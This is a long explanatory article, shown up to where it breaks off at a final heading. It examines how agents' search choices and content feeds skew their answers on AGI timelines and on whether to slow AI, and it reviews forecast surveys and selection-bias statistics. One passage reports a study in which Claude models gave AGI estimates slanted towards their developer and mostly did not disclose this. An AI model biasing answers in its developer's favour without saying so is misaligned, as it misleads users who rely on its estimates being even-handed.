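# How automated content feeds shape what AI agents conclude about contested AI questions

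## Agents, content feeds and contested questions about AI

An AI agent is a language model that decides for itself when to search, what to fetch and how to use the results. People now ask agents questions they once typed into a search engine, including some that nobody can yet answer, such as when AI will reach a given level of ability. A forecast of that date is called an AI timeline. The level most often in dispute is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI differ enough that two forecasters who name the same year may be predicting different things. The question is contested because informed people disagree about the date and no available evidence settles it. An agent's answer depends partly on its content feed, which is everything its tools deliver on the subject, whether the agent fetches the material for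 one question or a service collects it on a schedule.

### From a question to a year

Suppose a 24-year-old considering a law degree asks an agent when AGI will arrive. The agent answers "around 2031" and links to three pages.

The agent's first choice was whether to search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of the prompts and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Some of that gap may come from the instructions each company gives its model. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched for 478 prompts, down from 634. That is still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat, so the model itself seems to matter more. If the agent doesn't search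 and has no other feed, the year comes from training alone.

An agent that searches has to write a query. Nearly 80% of the prompts in the donated conversations had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The student's question might shrink to "AGI timeline expert forecast 2026". Searching for "AGI" misses writers who prefer "transformative AI" or "human-level machine intelligence", and searching for "forecast" misses people who think the concept is confused and so never publish a date. The agent also borrows terms from earlier turns of the conversation, so two people who ask the same question in the same words may trigger different searches.

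The query goes to a search API, a service that programs use, usually for a fee, to get ranked web addresses with short excerpts or full text. The service can return only what its index holds. This matters for AGI forecasts because most writing on them is in research organisations' blogs, discussion forums and prediction platforms rather than indexed academic journals, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The four chat platforms received an average of 5 to 14 addresses per query, and their search services favoured different sites.

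The agent usually gets a snippet with each address, a short excerpt that the service shows before the agent opens the page. A snippet containing the words "AGI by 2030" may well look more useful than one from a long essay whose estimate comes near the end. The agent opens a few pages, and what it reads there shapes what it looks for next. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a public research agent on debate questions in matched pairs. Both runs in a pair began with the same query over the same documents, but one ranking put supporting documents first and the other put opposing documents first. By the fourth search, the two runs had produced different queries in 63.9% of pairs and picked different sequences of documents in 75.0%.

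The agent then writes its answer, which omits most of the sources it retrieved. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT received about 43 addresses for each prompt that led to a search and cited 13% of them. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, Amani and colleagues traced between 14% and 53% of the claims in the answers to search results that the answer never cited. They could not trace a further 15% to 20% or more to any retrieved page. The three links under "around 2031" are therefore a poor guide to the claim's provenance, the record of who said it, when, and through which copies it reached the agent. The links also do not show whether the model has a source preference, a tendency to favour information because of the name attached to it when the content is the same.

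### Standing feeds

Some agents receive material before anyone asks a question. *Axios and Every test publishing for AI agents* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a public relations consultant in San Diego whose agent sends her a briefing every morning, drawn from her diary and the newsletters she follows. Publishers have begun to sell feeds for this purpose. In September 2026, the news company Axios announced Axios Direct, a feed of reporting on mergers and acquisitions. Its first customers are investment firms, which pay an annual fee, according to *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents* (Peterson, 2026). Axios also plans a feed that would go straight to individual subscribers' agents.

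Someone who follows AI could arrange the same thing with podcast transcripts and articles, delivered daily. A person or vendor chooses the sources in advance, limited by which paid sources they can access, so the wording of today's question doesn't affect what arrives. If the chosen podcasts never invite forecasters who expect AGI late in the century, those forecasters are missing every day, and an agent that predicts the same year for AGI each morning for a month may only be reflecting the same inputs. Such a feed can also have high concentration, meaning that a few outlets supply most of it.

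### Skew, error and overconfidence

People who complain about an agent's answer to a contested question tend not to distinguish between a skewed feed, a wrong answer and an answer more confident than the agent's evidence supports. Identifying each problem requires a different comparison, and any one of them can occur without the others.

Detecting a feed's skew requires a reference population, a set of people or documents to compare the feed with. Each member of that population has an inclusion probability, the chance of ending up in the feed. For example, a population of 100 forecasters might include 50 who expect AGI before 2035 and 50 who expect it later. If each of the early group has a 30% chance of inclusion and each of the late group has a 10% chance, the feed will contain on average 15 early forecasts and 5 late ones. Three quarters of what the agent reads will then point to an early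 date, even though the population is evenly split and every document is genuine. This is source-selection bias, a systematic difference between the sources used in an answer and the wider set that readers take them to represent.

Xiao and colleagues turn the same idea into a measurement. They fix a pool of N documents before the search begins and give each document a score Yᵢ between −1 and +1 for how strongly it supports one side of a claim. They then compare the pool's average score, θ* = (1/N) ΣYᵢ, with the average for the documents the agent read. On 36 debate questions, reversing the order of the documents moved the average of the first two documents read by 0.58 on this 2-point scale. In 49% of runs, that average fell into a different category (for, against or neutral) from the pool's. These figures come from a closed collection, very short reading lists and deliberately lopsided rankings,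 so they indicate how large the effect can get but are weak evidence of its usual size on the open web. The result also depends on the choice of pool. For AI timelines, the pool might be all published forecasts, all machine-learning researchers, or only people with a good forecasting record, and the same feed could look fair against one of these and badly skewed against another.

Whether an agent's answer is correct depends on the facts about AI, whatever mix of sources is in its feed. The answer "around 2031" is wrong if AGI, on some stated definition, arrives in 2045. A feed made up mostly of early forecasts will still lead an agent to the right answer if those forecasts are correct, while a representative feed will mislead it if most forecasters are mistaken. Concluding that short timelines are false therefore requires a separate argument about AI itself, beyond evidence that a feed leans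 towards them.

An answer is overconfident when it expresses more certainty than its sources support. The agent could have told the student that forecasts range from the next few years to late in the century and that the disagreement is unresolved. The same pages might have supported that answer better than they supported a single year.

### Why a known answer matters

Researchers can count the errors on factual questions. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, put 783 questions about fixed past facts to four models, first without web search and then with it. With search, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 73.1% to 86.8%. But their calibration error, the average gap between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right, also rose, from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

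Because the correct answers were known, annotators could also review a sample of the failed searches and identify which step went wrong. A badly worded query accounted for about half or more of the failures on these questions, and poor sources for most of the rest. Only 11% to 17% occurred because the model found the right information and then misused it.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a model's stated confidence only on questions it got wrong under every set-up they tried. On one set of general-knowledge questions, its average confidence was 0.88 without tools and 0.95 after training to use search. On competition mathematics, training to use a code interpreter lowered it from 0.97 to 0.87. They suggest this is because running code gives definite feedback, whereas search results are noisy and can make a wrong answer seem well supported. They used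 a single small model with 3 billion parameters, so the exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight, but Kale's much stronger models moved in the same direction when search was turned on.

None of this works for the student's question, because without a file of right answers nobody can pick out the failures and trace them back to a bad query. In *AI Predicts AGI* (2024), Davide, Torre and colleagues asked 16 models for the probability of AGI by 2030, and they accept that such forecasts have no definitive correct answer to score against. Their prompt did set conditions for counting AGI as achieved, one of which involved an AI system winning a journalism prize. Such conditions make a forecast checkable in principle, but only after the date has passed. Most older long-range forecasts were not even that precise, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda for the field.

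Forecasts about nearer events fall somewhere in between. *TimeSeek* (2026) compares ten models with and without search on 150 prediction-market questions, which eventually resolve. For questions still open, *ForecastBench* (2024) scores a model by its distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, on the grounds that crowds move towards the truth as the deadline approaches. The crowd forecast is a reasonable substitute for the outcome a week before an election, but for AGI it is just another opinion. It may well also appear in the agent's own feed, in which case the agent could score well by copying it.

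Overconfidence is easier to assess, since an evaluator can compare an answer's tone with its evidence without considering the outcome. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a framework for auditing AI research tools, counts an answer to a debate question as one-sided if it lacks either supporting or opposing statements, and as overconfident if it is one-sided and also gets the top confidence score. The test is easy to apply but lenient, because an answer with nine arguments for a 2031 date and one token objection passes however certain it sounds. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) sets a stricter rule, under which an agent should answer only when its evidence is clear and sufficient. The evidence on a contested question is never sufficient to fix a year, so an agent that followed this rule would have to refuse. A more useful standard for timelines would let the agent answer with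 a range, and the evaluator would check whether that range is as wide as the disagreement among informed people.

### What researchers have tested

Audits of AI search have mostly dealt with politics, health and general facts. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) measures the political leaning of the news sites that three companies' systems cite. Right-leaning sites made up 0.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 0.8% from Google's and 1.2% from Perplexity's. An audit like this depends on an existing left-to-right scale of news outlets, and a study of timelines would first have to build its own scale. It also leaves out the uncited results that inform many answers. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) checks whether four AI search engines cite machine-written pages when answering questions about politics, health and the environment.

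One audit does concern AI. In *Before AI agents act for us*, Omena, Tucci and Kishwar repeatedly asked GPT-4o about generative AI and about its own search methods between December 2024 and July 2025. They found that the model reused about 54.8% of its sources from round to round. Their prompts asked it to explain the technology, not to give a date.

Other researchers have asked models contested AI questions without giving them a feed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models, without web access, how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. A model may therefore have a narrow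 view before it reads anything, so a narrow answer alone is weak evidence of a narrow feed. Only about half of the variation among single answers reflected stable differences between models and settings, so an auditor would learn very little from comparing one answer given with a feed to one given without.

The wording of a prompt can also change a model's probability estimate. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) showed models a tweet that criticised language models and tagged an AI company, then asked how likely it was that any company would reach AGI with language models. The tag should not affect that probability, but Claude models gave answers that favoured Anthropic, their developer, and mostly did not disclose the influence. GPT models did not show this bias.

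No published study appears to have measured what agents' feeds contain on AI timelines, or how far a feed shifts the year an agent gives. We can therefore only infer these effects from studies of political news, debate questions and factual tests, which are a better guide to how feeds influence agents than to how much. Whether the subject is a tax or AGI, an agent has to word a query, accept a ranking and choose a few pages, and each step can favour some forecasters over others. An audit of election coverage can't show how much these steps affect an agent's answers on timelines, or whether they make its estimates earlier or later.

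## Who publishes forecasts about AI, and who does not

A search service can only return forecasts that somebody has written down. Most people with a view on when AGI will arrive never publish it, and those who do may expect different dates from the rest. An agent's feed can therefore lean towards early or late dates before the agent searches for anything.

### Why early dates reach print

In two web pages from around 2015, AI Impacts, a research project that studies forecasts about AI, gave reasons to expect published forecasts to lean towards early dates. One is that people are more likely to state a belief when they think others don't share it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", though probably fewer people believe it. Similarly, someone who expects AGI at about the same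 time as everyone else has little reason to write a book about it. But this tendency alone would lead people to publish very late dates as well as very early ones.

Concern about AI favours early dates in published forecasts, because people who expect human-level AI within ten years have more reason to discuss its consequences now than people who expect it in a century. AI Impacts suspects that publishers also prefer the more worrying claim. On 19 November 2026 the news site Defense One ran Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, with a headline that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. An expert's unchanged forecast of 2040 would be less likely to make a headline.

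Record-keeping also affects whose forecasts appear. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with Kapor betting that none would. The MIRI dataset, an early collection of AI predictions, listed Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's. It also included several forecasts of "70 years" from a group who had apparently been given three choices: within 70 years, much later, or never. The dataset recorded only the first answer, so the 70-year figure came largely from the wording of the question.

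A careful collector can fix that mistake, and AI Impacts tried to. The mistake is harder to notice and fix when writers leave their forecasts out. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the others don't. Someone who read all ten books would find only early forecasts. An agent has the same problem with every article on the economy of the 2040s that omits AGI because its author didn't think it worth mentioning.

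The last argument, from AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, starts from the idea that people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to go into AI research, and that the most hopeful of them are more likely to work on AGI. Their forecasts would then partly reflect optimism they had before they knew much about the subject. This skews the public record only if experts publish more than other people, which they do. About 80% of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers.

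AI Impacts roughly estimated the effects of publication bias and expert optimism on forecasts. It measured publication bias by comparing public statements with surveys. Surveys should suffer less from this bias because answering one takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and people mostly decide to take part before they see the questions. The median survey forecast was later than the median public statement by "less than a decade, at a very rough estimate". For expert optimism, the estimate was "decades". The median AGI researcher gave a date about 20 years earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI, who in turn gave an earlier date than people outside the field.

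Neither number is strong evidence. The comparison between groups used 41 statements made since 2000, only 6 of them from people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. AI Impacts also accepts that AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more. It made these estimates when most forecasts were decades away, so adding "decades" to a 2026 forecast of 2030 would not be a valid correction. The arguments are better evidence for the direction of the lean than for its size.

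### Recent forecasts side by side

The largest regular source of solicited forecasts about AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 to survey AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The latest AGI figures are in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

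*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey took place in October 2023, but the journal version came out in October 2025, so an agent that goes by publication date will think the forecasts are two years newer than they are. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers from 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, includes the forecast from the prediction platform Metaculus.

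In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and a conversation, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |
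| Other researchers in the same survey | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| 59 summit attendees (*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*) | February 2026 | AI can fully automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, manual work included | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2033 (medians) |
| Metaculus users (80,000 Hours) | February 2026 | A system meets four conditions, including general robotic abilities | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
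| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most 5 times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; median year 2050 if it happens |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; median year 2047 if it happens |
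| Dwarkesh Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI is at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | AI is more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |

The LEAP figure is easy to misquote because its median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. The overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The panel's conditional forecast is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall probability reaches 50% somewhere between those years. This is approximate because it treats the panel's medians as one person's beliefs. An agent that reports "experts say 50% by 2050" omits that condition and moves the forecast several years earlier. The definition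 of AGI also varies within the Institute's post, where a footnote sets the bar at "top human performance" instead of the 90th percentile.

The difference in definitions doesn't obviously explain the gap between LEAP and the summit. The summit's definition is easier to meet because it exempts up to a tenth of roles, but harder because it includes manual work. Several attendees said that including manual work pushed their dates later. Even so, the latest 50% date that any of the 59 gave was 2045, five years before the LEAP experts' median.

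Timing explains some of the difference between LEAP's forecasts and Patel's. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and a run of AI results in mathematics was a large part of the reason that changed. LEAP's panelists answered in the spring, before most of those results, and some of them may have changed their forecasts since. But Patel's change of mind led to a long essay, while a panelist whose forecast stayed the same had no such change to write about. If that is typical, a feed of articles will be more likely to include forecasts that changed than forecasts that didn't.

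Patel's podcast also had Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, as a guest that month. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Patel as saying that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Erdil, the sceptic of the group, disagreed with Kokotajlo mainly about whether AI systems doing AI research could make huge advances on a fixed stock of computing power. Erdil thought this was 10–20% likely over the next three years. An agent that followed only this podcast would find disagreement about the mechanism, but even the most cautious speaker expects full automation about ten years before the LEAP experts' median for AGI.

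LEAP also provides a new test of the claim that experts lean early, with mixed results. Asked when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037, which fits AI Impacts' argument. But superforecasters, who are not selected for AI expertise, said 2028, and their AGI date was also slightly earlier than the experts'.

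### Invitations and wording

Surveys avoid some of the problems of voluntary statements, but someone still chooses whom to ask. In the comments on the summit survey, one reader wrote that the attendees were "heavily selected for belief alignment" and guessed that they represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk. The reader also objected that organisers had circulated memos by prominent members of the group before polling it. An organiser accepted the point about selection but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter, titotal, pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to pursue a career in AI safety and so would never be at such a summit.

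This kind of selection narrows the range of answers as well as shifting the median. Half of the summit's 50% dates fell between 2031 and 2036. By one commenter's reading of a chart from the 2023 researcher survey, half of the researchers' dates for full automation fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120. A reader who saw only the summit's results would think the question was nearly settled.

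The 80,000 Hours review compares two groups of forecasters who used the same definition of AGI, which comes closer to isolating the effect of who makes the forecast. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT's release explains some of that gap of nearly two decades, but Samotsvety's deeper involvement with AI probably explains some of it too.

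The wording of a question can affect forecasts as much as the choice of respondents. Grace and colleagues found a 69-year difference between forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation", although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. They couldn't fully explain the gap. The occupation question came after several questions about particular jobs, and only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The survey also randomly assigned respondents to one of two ways of giving a forecast. The 50% point for "every task" was 17 years away when people named a year for a given probability, but 34 years away when they gave a probability for a given year. Because the assignment was random, different views in the two groups are unlikely to explain this result.

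Asking an open question also changes the results. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" The centre concluded that most were not preoccupied with extinction. A survey that asks for the probability of extinction gets a number even from people who would never have raised the subject.

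In November 2025, LEAP's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the experts had been asked to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected to the question, and titotal then explained why the predicted share of panelists differs from the probability of rapid progress.

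In an example close to titotal's, someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to call it rapid, and if it doesn't, they expect 20% to do so. Their average prediction of the vote is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which penalises the squared error. If the rule penalised the plain size of the error, the best answer would be 20%. It seems unlikely that many respondents did this sum, and one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question by mistake, so it is hard to say what the 23% measures.

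By early December, the Institute had corrected the sentence to read that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers still defended the design, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the panel's vote will be on record and can be used to score forecasters. They also argued that the report's main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that one bad question doesn't invalidate the report. An agent that picked up the original sentence from an early article would have no sign that it had been corrected.

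Bouchard's other complaint was that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. It had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots unloading dishwashers, by 2030. Respondents who expected less progress had no option to choose, and seeing so much progress labelled "slow" may have raised their estimates. One of the report's researchers replied that people only had to choose the best match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already arrived. In mathematics, the scenario has AI rarely producing new solutions to difficult problems, but Patel describes AI systems producing hundreds of important results in 2026. This weakens Bouchard's complaint, at least for mathematics. The missing option is still a flaw, because the survey couldn't show how many experts expected less progress.

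### When the over-represented group is right

Early forecasts may be right even if they are over-represented, and the last 18 months have tended to support them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to err on the optimistic side, though not by much. What they predicted within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

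The forecasts were much too low. In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI systems scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the panel's average, and the score reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

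The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

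Making a feed more representative can make it less accurate. Suppose that in mid-2025 an editor had found too many company leaders in a feed and replaced most of them with superforecasters and members of the public. The feed would have matched the spread of opinion better, but it would have been less accurate on most of these questions.

Todd's scoring has limits. Todd is one of the forecasters scored, and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Todd also wrote the 80,000 Hours review that describes company leaders as "most right recently", so it isn't independent support. A model that improves at mathematics usually improves at programming too, so several missed benchmarks may amount to one missed trend. Some cautious forecasts did well. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's own median for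 AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high.

Other attempts to score forecasts give less lopsided results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts from a survey about 2025 benchmarks with the outcomes. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews the dates that 352 AI researchers predicted in 2016 for 32 milestones and judges them "just right" overall. The researchers surveyed in 2022 were less accurate, since they didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027.

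*AI 2027*, at the fast end of the published range, was somewhat too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and later raised that to about 75%. Todd estimates 70–90%. That is a small error for a scenario that many readers took as an extreme case, and its revenue forecast was too low.

How much weight this record should carry for AGI forecasts depends on why the early forecasters did well. Company leaders see the next generation of models before anyone else, which helps with forecasts for the coming year but much less with forecasts for 2040. If the early forecasters did well because they understood the trend behind the benchmarks, their advantage should last longer. Todd attributes the slow forecasts to misjudging the trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and many forecasters expected it to return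 to the older rate. Eighteen months of results can't show whether the faster trend will continue until AGI, but they are a good reason not to discount a forecast just because it comes from an AI company.

### Whether to slow AI development

Informed people also disagree about whether to slow AI development. The answer depends partly on what people want, so no future event will settle the question the way the arrival of AGI would settle predictions of its date. An agent that answers it usually reports the opinion of some group, and opinions differ between groups.

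Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October 2026 poll of US adults in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. Researchers may be keener on AI than the public, but the difference may also reflect the three years between the polls or their different questions. A person can think AI is moving too fast without believing that a slower pace is the best hope for humanity.

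Researchers' views may also have changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. Unless both surveys asked comparable people the same question, the difference in results could reflect a change in the sample rather than a change of opinion.

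The details of the proposal also matter. The news site Common Dreams reported that 68% of more than 1,300 likely US voters supported a bill that would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) led with the finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A voter could consistently give both answers, since a temporary pause is a kind of slowing. But an agent that found only one of the polls would describe public opinion quite differently depending on which one it found.

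*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Someone could sign it while opposing a slowdown today, because it asks for the ability to slow down. The signatories also chose themselves. Knowing how many employees read the statement and declined to sign would help a good deal in judging opinion inside the companies, but that number isn't public.

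A feed that leans toward early or late AGI timelines may also lean on whether to pause AI development. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to call for a pause now, as Christiano does. In the summit survey, attendees who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.25). But company leaders gave some of the earliest dates while building the systems as fast as they could, so a feed full of their forecasts could combine early timelines with much less enthusiasm for a pause.

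## Why a larger feed does not cure a skewed one

Adding sources helps if an agent's feed leans towards early AGI dates by chance. An agent that reads three forecasts may happen to get three early ones, which is much less likely with thirty. But if early forecasts are more likely to reach the agent, the next thirty documents will lean the same way, and the average will settle on the wrong year.

### The bias of an average

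Suppose a reference population has N people. Person i expects AGI in year yᵢ and has an inclusion probability of πᵢ. On average the feed will contain Σπᵢ people, and their years will add up to Σπᵢyᵢ, so the average year in the feed will be close to Σπᵢyᵢ / Σπᵢ. Dividing the top and bottom by N gives the mean of πy divided by π̄, the mean inclusion probability. Subtracting the population's true mean, ȳ, leaves the bias:

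expected bias ≈ (mean of πy − π̄ȳ) / π̄ = Cov(π, y) / π̄

*Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives the same formula for online surveys that people choose to join. The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages, but the difference is small unless the feed is tiny.

The covariance, Cov(π, y), measures whether people with later dates tend to have higher or lower inclusion probabilities. It is calculated by multiplying the gap between each person's probability and the average probability, π̄, by the gap between their year and the average year, then averaging the results. It is negative when people with later dates tend to be missing. It is zero when inclusion probability and date are uncorrelated, so a feed can omit nearly everyone and still have no bias. The covariance is divided by π̄ because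 a gap of 0.1 between two groups' probabilities hardly matters if both are near 0.9, but matters a lot if both are near 0.1.

The numbers in this example are invented. Each of 100 forecasters gives one of three dates for AGI, and those who give the earliest date are five times as likely to appear in the feed as those who give the latest.

| Forecast | People in the population | Inclusion probability | Expected number in the feed |
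|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 2040 | 50 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 2060 | 30 | 0.1 | 3 |

The population's mean is 2043.8. The 23 people in the feed average about 2037.8, six years too early. The formula gives the same result. The covariance is −1.374 and the mean inclusion probability is 0.23, so the bias is −1.374 / 0.23, or about −6.0 years.

The share of people saying 2029 rises from 20% in the population to 43% in the feed. The formula works for shares too, if y is 1 for people who give that date and 0 for everyone else. This is useful when some forecasters answer "never" and so have no year to average. The median is 2040 in both, but only because so many people chose that date.

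Small advantages can multiply into a fivefold gap. If early forecasters are 1.7 times as likely to publish, their pages are 1.7 times as likely to rank highly, and the agent is 1.7 times as likely to open their highly ranked pages, the combined advantage is 1.7³, or about 4.9.

If every inclusion probability doubles, the feed contains 20, 20 and 6 people from the three groups, and its average is still 2037.8. The covariance and the mean probability both double, so the changes cancel out.

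### What the extra sources are worth

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error of any sample's average, whether or not the sample is random:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of views in the population, which is larger when people disagree more, and f is the fraction of the population in the sample. ρ is the "data defect correlation", the correlation across the whole population between a person's view and an indicator that equals 1 if the person is in the sample and 0 if not. In the example, σ is 11.4 years, f is 0.23 and ρ is −0.29, which again gives an error of about −6 years.

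Meng uses this expression to calculate an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would have the same typical error:

effective size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

The invented feed has an effective size of 3.6, so its 23 sources carry about as much information on the mean as 3.6 forecasters drawn at random. Doubling the feed to 46 sources leaves the effective size at 3.6, because ρ grows in magnitude to −0.48 and offsets the increase in f.

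The extra sources make the wrong answer look more certain, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2034 to 2042 for the first feed and from roughly 2035 to 2041 for the doubled feed. The true mean, 2043.8, lies outside both intervals, and further outside the second.

Growth does help once the feed includes everyone in the over-represented group. The doubled feed contains all 20 people who said 2029, so new forecasters must come from the other groups. If those groups' chances of inclusion doubled again, the feed would include 72 of the 100 people and average about 2040.3. That is still 3.5 years early, and only about as accurate as an average from ten people chosen at random. A real feed on AI timelines is unlikely to include close to that share of everyone with an informed view.

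Meng's example was the 2016 US presidential election, in which survey data suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump voters. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than those from a random sample of about 400. Such a small correlation causes so much error because the population is so large. In a population of N, random sampling typically produces a chance correlation of about 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.1 for 100 forecasters but less than 0.0001 for the US electorate.

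Polling from the 2024 election shows how little extra respondents can add. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) calculated effective sample sizes for each state in a survey of 60,000 Americans. For estimating Trump's vote share, the 4,222 respondents in Texas were worth 19 random respondents, and the 85 in Vermont were worth 12. The calculation included people who didn't vote, which probably makes the survey look somewhat worse than it was. But even among confirmed voters, the average correlation between responding and voting for Trump was only about a third smaller.

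### Large surveys of vaccination

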